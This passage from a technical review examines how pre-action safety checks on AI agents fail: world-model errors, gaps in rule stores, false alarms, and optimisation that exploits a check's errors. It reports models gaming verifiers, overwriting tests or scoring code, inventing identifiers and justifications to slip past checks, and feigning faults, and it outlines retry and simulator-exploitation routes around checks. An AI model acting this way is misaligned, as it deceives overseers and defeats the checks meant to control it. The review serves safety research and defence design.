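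Nearly all of the reduction in harmful completions came from checking each action. With Qwen as the agent, screening requests alone lowered the rate only from 43 to 38 per cent, while checking actions alone lowered it to 13 per cent. In 136 of the 150 high-risk tasks, the request itself looked harmless. For instance, a user might ask the agent to read the latest post in a notes app, and the post contains an instruction to buy shares.

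Training mainly reduced false alarms. With the untrained Qwen model as the guard, harmful completions were almost as rare, at 14 per cent, but the guard refused 29 per cent of low-risk tasks, compared with 17 per cent after training.

Yu and colleagues also tested the predictions separately. SeerGuard's model answered 76.2 per cent of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 70.2 per cent for the untrained model and 83.2 per cent for people. When tested on recordings of complete phone sessions, it flagged 81 of the 102 unsafe sessions, but also 41 of the 102 safe ones.

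A model trained only to predict phone screens predicted them slightly better than the untrained model, at 71.4 per cent, but it detected fewer of the unsafe sessions, 52 compared with 65.

### Which prediction errors change a decision

Overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a world model is good enough. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, showed this in a small grid where an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six cover things that matter for the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key, and six cover distractions, such as a colour and a randomly moving object.

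Wang and colleagues took a perfect simulator and added errors to chosen numbers. One version was wrong mostly about distractions and another mostly about things that mattered, but their total errors differed by only 1 per cent. A planner reached the goal in 97 per cent of attempts using the first version and 37 per cent using the second.

Which simulator errors matter depends on the task. Wang and colleagues made a second version of the game in which the colour showed which of two goals was safe. A simulator that was often wrong about the colour had not lowered success in the first version, but in the second it lowered success from 97 to 82 per cent.

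Learned models have particular trouble with rare events. One network learned the game from 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. Its average errors looked small, but it did not predict that the agent would be holding the key after picking it up, so the planner treated the door as impassable and never reached the goal. Similarly, if one command in 200 damages a machine, a model that always predicts "no damage" is right 99.5 per cent of the time but useless as a check, because it misses every harmful command.

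Wang and colleagues proposed measuring error only on the numbers that matter. This measure worked well for the simulators they had altered themselves but not for the seven networks that learned from data. The network with the lowest error on it reached the goal in only 4 per cent of attempts. They recommend testing the critical events directly, which requires knowing what those events are.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) separates errors that are the same for every action the agent is considering from errors that distort the differences between actions. When one world model predicted five steps ahead on four tasks, the shared errors made up 68 to 89 per cent of the total. Retraining can lower the total error by reducing the shared part while the model gets worse at telling actions apart.

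An error that is the same for every action may do no harm in a planner that only ranks actions, but it can make a check fail when the check has to pass or block a single action. A model that underestimates the damage from every action by the same amount can rank them correctly and still pass all of them, including those it should block.

### Errors that build up over several steps

A learned model that looks several steps ahead uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Li and colleagues report that trained models predict a single step in some text games with about 99 per cent accuracy. If errors are independent and none corrects itself, the chance that all n predictions are right is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90 per cent for 10 steps, 61 per cent for 50 and 37 per cent for 100. With 95 per cent accuracy per step, the chance is 60 per cent for 10 steps and 8 per cent for 50.

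Real errors don't follow this formula exactly. In Wang and colleagues' grid, the planner rounded positions to the nearest square, so small errors disappeared. Larger errors put the agent in the wrong square and harmed the plan more the further ahead the planner looked. Errors on the distractions did no harm, however far ahead it looked. A network can also mispredict one kind of event every time, and averaging over many imagined futures does not correct this. An agent trained to do well in the simulator may learn to rely on such errors.

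A check can limit the build-up of errors by predicting one step, letting the agent act, and then observing the real state before predicting again, as SeerGuard does. But a one-step forecast may miss harm that comes later, so SafePred uses a general judgement about later consequences instead of a chain of predicted screens. This avoids compounding errors, but leaves no intermediate predictions to compare with what happens.

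In a copy of the real system, a tester can sometimes trigger delayed harm early. For instance, a tester who starts the package manager right after the Python change doesn't have to predict everything that would happen before someone next used it.

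## Gaps in the store, false alarms and their cost

A graph, a manual or a set of rules, unlike a copy of the machine, contains only what someone put into it, and rules about actions always leave something out. In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith describe three reasons for this, known as the qualification, ramification and frame problems. In one of their examples, a robot is about to move a bookcase in a room that also has a plant, a picture and two ventilation ducts in the floor.

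The qualification problem is that an action can fail for more reasons than anyone can list. A rule for a robot moving a bookcase might require the new spot to be free, but the bookcase could also be screwed to the wall, or the robot's battery could run out halfway.

The ramification problem is that nobody can list everything that moving a bookcase will change. A television on its bottom shelf moves with it. If a plant is standing on one of the room's two air ducts and the bookcase ends up on the other, the room becomes stuffy, so a rule about moving furniture would also have to cover ventilation.

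An action leaves most facts unchanged, such as the plant being on its duct and the picture being on the wall, and the frame problem is that the rules have to cover these facts too. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, listing which actions leave which facts unchanged could take nearly 100,000 entries. Winslett (1988) calls the ramification problem, which concerns the facts that must change, the dual of the frame problem.

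STRIPS needs no entries for what an action leaves unchanged, because it assumes that an action changes only what its rule lists. But if the rule for moving a bookcase doesn't mention that the bookcase can block the air ducts, STRIPS would predict that the air stays fresh even when the ducts are blocked.

### Exceptions to the exceptions

In *Circumscription*, McCarthy illustrates the qualification problem with a rowboat. Someone can row the boat across a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other. However long the list of requirements becomes, someone can think of another.

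McCarthy's answer is a single general rule, that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The program assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. If it later receives the fact that the boat leaks, it withdraws its conclusion that the boat can cross. The assumption works in a puzzle, where by convention nothing exists that the puzzle or common sense doesn't imply. In real life, McCarthy writes, it is only a conjecture, and it is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. Any check that passes an action because nothing in the store rules it out relies on the same conjecture.

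Exceptions to a rule can have exceptions of their own. Ginsberg and Smith start with the rule that a robot can't move a block to a spot where another block stands. The move is possible if the two blocks are connected, because the second block moves out of the way as the first arrives, but not if a third block stands in the second one's path. Even without connections, the rule forbids n(n − 1) moves for n blocks, or 9,900 for 100 blocks.

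Ginsberg and Smith propose predicting the result of an action first, then checking it against general laws, such as that two objects can't occupy the same place. This is much shorter than listing every exception, but a law doesn't determine what happens when an action would violate it. For example, given the law that an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust, a potato in the tailpipe might stop a car from starting, or the engine might blow the potato out. Someone still has to specify which laws can prevent which actions.

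Side effects raise a similar difficulty. Thielscher's *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing* gives the example of a lamp that is on exactly when two switches are in the same position. The rule for flipping the first switch lists only that switch as changing, so the predicted state violates this law. Changing the lamp would fix the prediction, but so would flipping the second switch, and the law alone doesn't determine which is correct. Thielscher therefore adds a list of which things can directly influence which others. From the list and the law, a program can work out that flipping one switch changes the lamp and not the other switch.

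The same method could help with the Python case. The law would be that the package manager works only with the system's original Python version, and the list would record that the version influences the package manager. A program could then derive the damage from a rule that mentions only the link, but somebody would have to supply the law first. Ginsberg and Smith also set aside obstacles that a system's vocabulary cannot express, and no calculation inside the store will find them.

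A fourth kind of gap opens when the world changes after the store is finished. For example, an update might remove an option, or a colleague might move a file a minute after the agent looked up its location. Rules learned from logs go out of date in the same way, and the bounds researchers compute for uncertain models usually assume that the probabilities stay fixed.

### Coverage measured on shell commands

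Althoubi measured the effect of such gaps on 9,930 commands for 482 programs installed on one Linux machine. A fifth were valid commands from human-written cheat sheets. Althoubi made the rest by damaging commands in one of four ways: naming a program that doesn't exist, breaking the syntax, using a long option the program doesn't have (such as --colour), or using a short option it doesn't have (such as -c).

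The checker uses the shell's own parser to test the syntax and a standard utility to test whether the program is installed. It also compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual.

| Tests in use | Bad commands caught (%) | Valid commands questioned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5 | 0.0 |
| Program exists, syntax | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Those two and long options | 73.5 | 2.3 |
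| Those two and all options | 95.8 | 10.0 |
| The same, abstaining on one ambiguous kind of option | 95.8 | 7.0 |

The first two tests caught half of the errors with no false alarms. This result was largely guaranteed, because Althoubi had used the same parser and utility to confirm that the damaged commands were bad. The tests are still exact, because a command that the shell can't parse won't run. But they can give wrong results for an unfinished fragment or a user's own abbreviation for a command, and Althoubi recommends abstaining in such cases.

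Gaps in the option lists caused both missed errors and false alarms. The checker had a usable list for 91.1 per cent of the programs. It let every option through for the rest, so it caught only 91.6 per cent of the commands with bad options. When a list was incomplete, the checker flagged valid commands. All 198 false alarms involved real options that the extraction had missed. They came from 95 programs, with at most eight from each, so no single repair would remove many of them.

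About 30 per cent of the false alarms involved a single dash followed by several letters, which can be one option or several run together. When the checker abstained on this form, the false-alarm rate fell from 10.0 to 7.0 per cent. Detection stayed the same, but it could not have fallen in this test because none of the errors Althoubi planted took that form. A real agent might well invent such options, and a checker that abstained would miss them.

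Althoubi also tried the checker on 42 commands that a Claude model had written, and all of them were valid. This result is consistent with a true error rate for the model of up to about 7 per cent. Because the sample contained no mistakes to catch, the test couldn't measure how many of an agent's real mistakes the checker would catch.

### Edits that go out of date

Althoubi's second experiment shows that an agent's edit can corrupt a file if the file changes even slightly after the agent reads it. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and specified the correct result of each one in advance. When the contents of a file had shifted by one line, edits that gave line numbers never hit the right place, and they corrupted 99.1 per cent of the files without producing an error message. Even when the file had not changed, edits that named a function altered a different function with the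 same name in 12.7 per cent of cases.

A line number is a small piece of stored knowledge about a file, and an editor cannot check from the number alone whether it is still correct. If an edit instead quotes the text it will replace, the editor searches for that text and reports an error when it finds no match.

Exact quotation never altered the wrong place in these trials, but it succeeded on only 17.6 per cent of the files that had changed. When the editor also accepted approximate matches, success rose to 97.7 per cent, and the remaining 2.3 per cent were silent errors. For edits with two or more parts, silent errors reached 39.3 per cent. Althoubi then built a tool that accepts an approximate match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next best. The tool made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only about half of the single edits to changed files.

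### When most actions are good

When the checker could abstain, 98.2 per cent of its objections to commands were correct. This figure is high because four in five commands in the benchmark were bad.

Suppose instead that 1 per cent of an agent's commands are bad. Among 10,000 commands, 100 are bad, and the checker catches about 96 of them. It also questions 7 per cent of the 9,900 good ones, which makes 693 false alarms. Of its 789 objections, only about 12 per cent are correct. In general, if r is the share of actions that are bad, d the share of these that the check catches, and f its false-alarm rate, then the share of correct objections is

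rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

If only one command in 1,000 were bad, 1.4 per cent of the objections would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1 per cent for half of the objections to be correct when one command in 100 is bad. The two exact tests avoid this problem because their false-alarm rate, f, is zero, so every objection is correct however rare errors are.

Kekatos and colleagues' approval rules flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. At that rate, if one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about 2 per cent of the flags would be correct.

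A check can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. In the example with 10,000 commands, there are about seven false alarms for each bad command caught, so the check is useful if stopping one bad command matters more than avoiding seven needless interruptions. That is obviously true for a command that deletes a production database, but probably not for one that would only have produced an error message. At least half of Althoubi's bad commands are harmless in this way, since the shell rejects commands with a missing program or broken syntax.

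### False alarms over a long task

The more steps an agent takes, the more chances the check has to be wrong. If a check blocks 1 per cent of good actions, and each block is independent of the others, the chance of at least one false block in a 50-step task is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If it blocks 7 per cent, the chance is 97 per cent. Real false alarms tend to cluster, though. If the store lacks one option of one program, the gap affects every task that needs that option and no others.

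The damage from false blocks depends on how often the agent can find another way to continue. If a check wrongly blocks 1 per cent of steps and the agent recovers from nine in ten of those blocks, about 5 per cent of 50-step tasks fail as a result. If it recovers from only one in five, 33 per cent fail.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how checking affects whole conversations. Its agents handled airline bookings and retail orders for simulated customers and had to follow company rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. In the checked version, a verifier with the rules in its prompt examined each action before it ran. The agent could revise a rejected action, but after three rejected attempts in one turn, the last one ran anyway. The verifier was the same language model that ran the agent, so the study tested a critic rather than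 a curated store. The table shows the percentage of airline tasks completed.

| Agent | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | By the end | By the end, with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no check | 16.0 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, checked | 9.3 | 20.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4-9B, no check | 2.7 | 14.7 | 28.7 | 0.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, checked | 3.3 | 14.0 | 25.3 | 4.7 |

Checking delayed GPT-OSS-20B's successes but did not reduce them, and the final differences are within the variation between runs. Across both models and both kinds of task, the checked agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The check added little safety, and even with it, hardly any run finished the task without breaking a rule.

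Allowing more turns did not solve this. In a separate series of retail tests, Sah and colleagues varied the limit from 10 to 80 turns. GPT-OSS-20B's success rate rose from 3.2 per cent with 15 turns to 5.2 per cent with 30 and then stopped rising, while safe success stayed near zero. The model completed about 21 per cent of the same tasks in the main experiment, so the trend across turn limits is more informative than the rates themselves.

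The verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of the actions that broke a rule, but one violation is enough to make a run unsafe. In 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, the agent used an identifier it had made up. In one run without a check, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. A program could catch such inventions exactly by rejecting any identifier that has not appeared earlier in the session. Sah and colleagues proposed such a gate but did not test it.

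They also emphasise how rarely agents recovered after a rejection, but task completion was only slightly lower in runs with rejections alone (18.7 per cent) than in runs with no rejections or tool errors (21.3 per cent). It was much lower in runs with tool errors, at 13.1 per cent with tool errors alone and 7.7 per cent with both. These agents were weak to begin with. With FORGE, which uses exact rules and was tested on agents running much stronger models, success rose on the tasks where the system blocked something.

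### Drug-interaction alerts in hospitals

For more than two decades, hospitals have used curated stores to check human decisions. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it and the patient's other drugs against a database of harmful combinations. If it finds a match, it shows an alert, which the doctor can usually override.

Doctors override most drug-drug interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8 per cent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. The rate can be higher when all kinds of medication alerts are included. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* describes records with 850,672 such alerts from 2023,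 of which clinicians overrode 98 per cent.

An override does not prove that an alert was a false alarm. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may dismiss an alert and then stop one of the drugs or order a heart test. Researchers therefore ask pharmacists or doctors to judge whether each override was appropriate, and the results vary widely between studies. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found that reviewers judged from 0 to 95 per cent of interaction alert overrides appropriate. In the more recent review by O'Sullivan and colleagues, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2 to over 90 per cent.

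Some of this spread comes from the alerts themselves. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary-care practices that had already removed many unimportant alerts. It sampled 496 overrides from the doctors who overrode alerts most often and judged 68.2 per cent appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

The reasons doctors give for overriding drug alerts often point to gaps in the store. The patient may have already taken both drugs without trouble, or the medication list may be out of date. The software may also have misread the prescription. These false alarms can hide important alerts. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians also overlook alerts that could have prevented harm.

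There is little evidence on whether drug interaction alerts benefit patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts had a modest effect on what doctors prescribed, but no significant effect on the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimated odds of such an interaction were 14 per cent lower with alerts, but the data were consistent with anything from 44 per cent lower to 34 per cent higher, so a useful benefit is still possible.

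A store can also miss a common error for a long time. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In early 2024, the hospital's software flagged the dose of one nasal spray two to four times a month. In April, pharmacists revised the rule for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the software flagged 3,022 prescriptions. Over the year, 85 per cent of the prescriptions flagged for this reason did not go ahead, so doctors seem mostly to have accepted the new rule. The earlier figures would not have revealed the gap, because a check leaves no record of the errors it misses.

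The hospital evidence applies best to people who approve an agent's actions. Like doctors, they see many objections, most of them probably wrong, and can start dismissing them out of habit. The evidence applies less well to automatic blocks, which don't weaken with repetition. It also applies less well to agents that can override a check themselves, because doctors often have a good reason to override, such as having known the patient for years, while an agent may have no information that the store lacks.

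### Choosing a response

When a check finds a problem, or can't settle the case, its designer has several options.

| Response | If the action is bad | If the action is good |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | The harm does not happen | The agent loses a step or fails the task |
| Warn and let it run | The harm happens unless the agent changes course | Little is lost, although frequent warnings lose their effect |
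| Abstain | The outcome depends on what the system does by default | The same |
| Ask a person | The person may stop it | The person and the agent lose time |
| Explain the problem and have the agent replan | The agent may find a safe way, or a variant that the check misses | The agent spends extra steps and may choose a worse plan |
| Switch to a safe fallback | The harm is limited if the fallback really is safe | The fallback interrupts good work and may do damage itself |

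The Shanghai hospital's software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024 and responded in one of three ways. When it only displayed a reminder, 1 per cent of the prescriptions were stopped. The figure was 54 per cent when the doctor had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and 97 per cent when the doctor had no option but to revise it. The hospital did not assign these responses at random, so part of the difference may reflect the kinds of problem involved.

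Review by a pharmacist stopped few prescriptions. If a doctor gave a reason for keeping a prescription and a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond, or the prescription went through. Only 1,384 of the objections led to such a review. The pharmacist ran out of time in 21 per cent of these cases and approved 80 per cent of the rest. Doctors rejected a pharmacist's refusal 60 times, and 58 of those prescriptions went ahead. A similar check on agents, with a short time limit and approval by default, would let through most of the actions it was meant to stop.

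Althoubi suggests that the exact tests should block a command and that a suspicious option should only produce a warning. Wrong blocks are then nearly impossible, and the agent gets a warning on 7 per cent of its valid commands. However, the exact tests catch only half of the bad commands in the benchmark, and most of those would have produced a visible error anyway.

Whether a check should block an action depends as much on the possible harm as on the certainty of the objection. A warning may be enough for an edit that the agent can undo. If a command would delete a database or send money, even an uncertain objection can justify a block, because preventing one such loss outweighs many interruptions.

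What should happen when a checker abstains also depends on the action. Althoubi's checker lets a command run when it has no option list for the program, which is reasonable for a command that only searches files. If the store has no entry for an action that the agent can't undo, the safer default is to hold the action until another check settles the case, such as a trial in a copy of the machine or a review by a person with enough time to look at it.

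## How optimisation exploits a check's errors

The main studies of pre-action checks assume that the agent is mistaken, not malicious, so their detection rates do not measure how well the checks resist gaming.

Three processes can select for bad actions that a check wrongly passes. An agent can try different actions until the check accepts one. Developers can train the agent with a reward for passing. Or someone, possibly the agent itself, can change the store or the information that the check receives. Repeated attempts and training don't change the check, and neither requires an intent to get around it.

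### Repeated attempts

Suppose a check wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad actions, and an agent responds to each refusal by trying a different bad action. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k bad actions passes is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 14 per cent for 3 attempts, 40 per cent for 10 and 64 per cent for 20.

A deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same action in the same state, so an agent gains nothing by repeating an action. But each new variant of the action gives the agent another chance to find a case the check gets wrong. If the check is a language model, even an exact repeat may get a different answer.

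Real errors are rarely independent. Two variants of a command often depend on the same missing fact, so the check passes both or neither. If 5 per cent of tasks had a gap that let every variant through, and the other tasks had no gaps, 20 attempts would get past the check no more often than one. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this clustering in 24,998 sets of eight answers to the same maths problem. A single verifier's errors within a set had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts were worth about 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones. Some of the clustering may be due to differences in difficulty between problems.

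Dependence between attempts can also help the search. An agent that reads the reason for each refusal can change the part of the action that caused the refusal, and may then get a bad action through sooner than it would if the attempts were independent.

Much also depends on how often the agent proposes something good, since the search ends as soon as anything passes. Let α be the share of proposals that are good and ε the share of bad ones that the check passes. If the check passes every good proposal, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of passed proposals that are bad as

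(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

With ε at 5 per cent, if 90 per cent of an agent's proposals are good, only 0.6 per cent of those that pass are bad. That share rises to 49 per cent if only 5 per cent of its proposals are good. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in programs that models rewrote until they passed human-written tests. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts were on hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. When wrong programs were penalised, further attempts soon did more harm than good. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

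### Exploiting a simulator

An agent that plans inside a simulator can easily try thousands of actions, so it can find the simulator's rare errors. Roboticists described this problem in the 1990s, when controllers tuned in simulation relied on physics that did not hold for real robots.

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents inside a neural network's imitation of a video game in which the player must dodge fireballs. One version of the network could not produce fireballs. Agents trained there usually got the perfect score of 2,100, then did worse than random play in the real game. *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same work, describes an agent that sometimes found movements that made fireballs vanish after they were fired. Such an agent tends to reach situations unlike those in the network's training data, where the network's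 predictions are least reliable.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this weakness is close to universal. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one way of acting above another that gives better results in reality. If an agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions freely, any model that ranks behaviours differently from how they rank in reality is exploitable, unless it rates them all as equally good. For any such model, some small adjustment to the agent's behaviour improves results in the model but worsens them in reality, so the model ranks the behaviours before and after the adjustment the wrong way round.

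The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and the reversal may be tiny. A second result limits its size. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the model's next-state probabilities are wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points in total. Suppose also that the model predicts more reward for one behaviour when another would in fact earn more. For an agent planning about 10 steps ahead, the predicted and real differences in reward cannot both exceed about 0.1, which is 1 per cent of the maximum reward. At 100 steps the limit is about 10, or 10 per cent of the maximum.

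Short plans are therefore safer. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. On one simulated control task, the rewards it predicted were close to the rewards it received, so it did not seem to be exploiting errors in its model.

A check that uses the same simulator the agent planned with offers no protection against that simulator's errors. The agent chose the action because the simulator predicted a good result, and the check will get the same prediction.

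### Training against an automatic verifier

Developers now routinely train language models by rewarding answers that an automatic verifier accepts, such as programs that pass tests. The method has made models much better at mathematics and coding, but it rewards a wrong answer as much as a right one if the verifier accepts both.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a small example in which a model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong at the start but right at the end. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The model had half a billion parameters, and 30 per cent of the demonstrations it had trained on earlier contained wrong answers of this kind, so the later training amplified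 a tendency the model already had.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect the problem from the training records alone. The verifier returns the same verdicts whether all the answers it accepts are right or some are wrong, so the records are the same in both cases.

Larger models also learn to satisfy a verifier without doing the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer a rule from examples, such as that trains carrying a red car go east. The verifier checked only whether an answer gave the right direction for each example train. Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3 sometimes listed the eastbound trains by name instead of stating a rule. GPT-5-mini did this 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 at high. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not been trained against verifiers, never did it.

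These models differ in many other ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model with different verifiers. One verifier used the original test, and the other renamed the trains before testing the answer, which leaves a real rule valid but breaks a list of names. Only the copy trained on the original test developed a growing gap between its scores on the two tests.

A more accurate verifier reduces the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a language model to decide which checklist items each answer satisfied. Three stronger models not used in training judged the same answers. The table shows how often all three rejected an item that the training verifier had just begun to credit.

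| Verifier used in training | Medical questions (%) | Science questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39, rising to 65 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21, no upward trend | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

Even with the better verifier, judges who did not use the checklist preferred the model's answers from before training. The checklists mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and after training the model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

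An exact verifier can have the same weakness if it checks the wrong requirement. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write short programs that provably met their formal specifications without performing the intended task, because the specifications were too weak to require it. The risk is greater when the model also writes the specification, since a proof then shows only that the program meets whatever specification the model chose, as *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out.

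### Why some flawed verifiers do little damage

A flawed verifier does not always ruin training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a coding model on the same 250 tasks. Zhang rewarded some copies with the original tests, about three per task, and others with about 105 additional tests per task. On new tasks, the copies trained with the additional tests did only 0.2 percentage points better, and the data ruled out an advantage of more than 0.75 points.

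The original tests did reward wrong programs. About 48 per cent of the programs that passed them but failed the additional tests contained real bugs. But the share of such programs did not grow during training, and untrained models already wrote the same programs. Zhang registered the main comparison in advance and repeated the design with two other models. All three models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and were trained for 400 steps, so the result may not hold for longer training or more capable models.

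In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. In one version, the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. In another, it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64. Its error rate was therefore the same in both.

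Before training, 12.8 per cent of the network's accepted answers were wrong. After training, this fell to 2.5 per cent when the wrong answers differed from problem to problem, but it ended at 16.0 per cent when they were the same. True accuracy ended at 97.4 per cent in the first case and 84.0 per cent in the second. The network uses the same weights for every problem, so rejecting an answer on one problem makes the network less likely to give it on others, and accepting an answer makes the network more likely to repeat it. The rise from 12.8 to 16.0 per cent was within the margin of error, but a higher learning rate produced a large, consistent rise.

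By the same reasoning, a flaw in a general rule about all commands should be more dangerous in training than a missing fact about one program. Nobody has tested this on a store used to check agents' actions.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Designers might reward an agent for accurate forecasts because wrong ones cause harm. The agent can earn that reward by learning more about its environment, but also by choosing actions whose results are easy to predict. In an extreme version, which philosophers call the dark room problem, a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise could stay in an empty, dark room.

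*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports something similar in the household game ALFWorld. Before each step, agents predicted where they would be, whether they would see any objects, and whether a container would be open or closed. They earned a small reward when their prediction score rose from one step to the next, and a much larger one for completing the task.

Without the prediction reward, models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters completed 17.9, 42.9 and 45.0 per cent of games. With it, they completed 0, 0.7 and 0 per cent, and their prediction accuracy reached 100 per cent. A collapsed agent visited an average of 1.25 places per game, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and 93 per cent of its actions repeated the previous one. It also attempted fewer invalid actions, so a check that counted only those would have scored it above the healthy agent.

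The training method made a small reward dominant. It compared several attempts at the same task by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. When every attempt failed, the prediction scores supplied most of the remaining differences. If s is an attempt's prediction score, s̄ the group's average, σ the standard deviation and λ the weight on prediction, the adjusted reward is approximately

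(λs − λs̄) / (λσ) = (s − s̄) / σ.

The weight cancels out, so making it ten times smaller did not prevent the collapse. When Wang removed the division, the 4-billion-parameter agent completed 52.9 per cent of games, but an agent trained the same way without any prediction reward completed 57.9 per cent. Removing the division after the collapse did not help.

The collapse therefore depends on the training method, and other researchers have used prediction rewards successfully. Wang tested one family of models and one kind of prediction reward, and ran most versions only once. But the incentive to choose predictable actions is more general. An agent that repairs a damaged installation can't be sure of many of the outcomes, while one that does nothing can forecast the result almost perfectly. Predictable actions can also be harmful, since the result of deleting a folder is easier to forecast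 than the result of fixing the program inside it.

### Changing what the check reads

Some models have interfered with the checks themselves. Helff and colleagues cite cases in which models overwrote the tests for their code or changed the program that scored it. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had tried to find out how an evaluation was scored.

An agent can also mislead a check without access to the check's rules. In MENTOR's tests, for example, agents invented an urgent reason for a business-class ticket. *Gaia2* (2026) found in one set of training experiments that an agent had learned to add complicated text to its actions, which led the language model judging them to accept wrong actions.

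Stores that grow from experience can also be corrupted by false records. If an agent wrote the maintenance logs that OntoAct learns from and recorded a failed repair as a success, whether by mistake or deliberately, OntoAct might learn a rule that recommended the repair.

### Testing the defences

Keeping a check out of the training reward prevents training from fitting the agent to that check's errors. The three judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study could reveal the weak verifier's mistakes partly because the model had never trained against those judges. But if developers train ten versions of an agent and release the one that the check blocks least often, they may still be selecting for the check's errors.

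A separate, held-out check can expose gaming of the first one if the two have different weaknesses. Helff and colleagues did this with little extra work by renaming the trains and testing the same answer again. Choosing a stronger judge may be less effective. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak verifier made about seven times as many wrong acceptances as their strong one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions.

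Moya and colleagues audited some or all of the accepted answers and trained the model away from those that were wrong. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2 per cent of the model's answers were correct, and when they audited a quarter, 95.2 per cent were. Their audits were always right, but real audits would sometimes be wrong. Once audits influence training, developers also need another held-out check to find out whether the model has learned to satisfy the auditor.

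Limiting retries reduces the search directly. In the example with a 5 per cent miss rate, cutting the number of attempts from 20 to 3 lowers the chance of a miss from 64 to 14 per cent. The limit has to apply to the goal, because a program that counts each command separately treats every variant as a first attempt. BlackSwan and the verifier that Sah and colleagues tested both let a rejected action run after a few attempts, so an agent that keeps trying always gets its action through. Holding the action for a person to review avoids this, but it also stops honest agents that needed a fourth attempt.

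Write protection keeps the agent from editing the store, and recording each fact's source lets people find and remove facts from unreliable sources. Neither helps against repeated attempts or training, which can exploit errors in a store the agent hasn't altered. Write protection also slows corrections, so an agent needs a way to propose changes for others to confirm. An agent's own statements are a poor source of facts. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) reports that GPT-4o agents sometimes invented technical faults when their instructions left no honest way to answer a user.

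Comparing forecasts with real outcomes can catch errors that the agent and the check share. For example, the agents that scored perfectly in the imitation video game failed as soon as they played the real one. For an irreversible action, such evidence comes too late, though it can protect the next agent. A developer who then rewards a close match between forecast and outcome also creates the incentive that Wang studied.

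### Easier to repair, or easier to learn?

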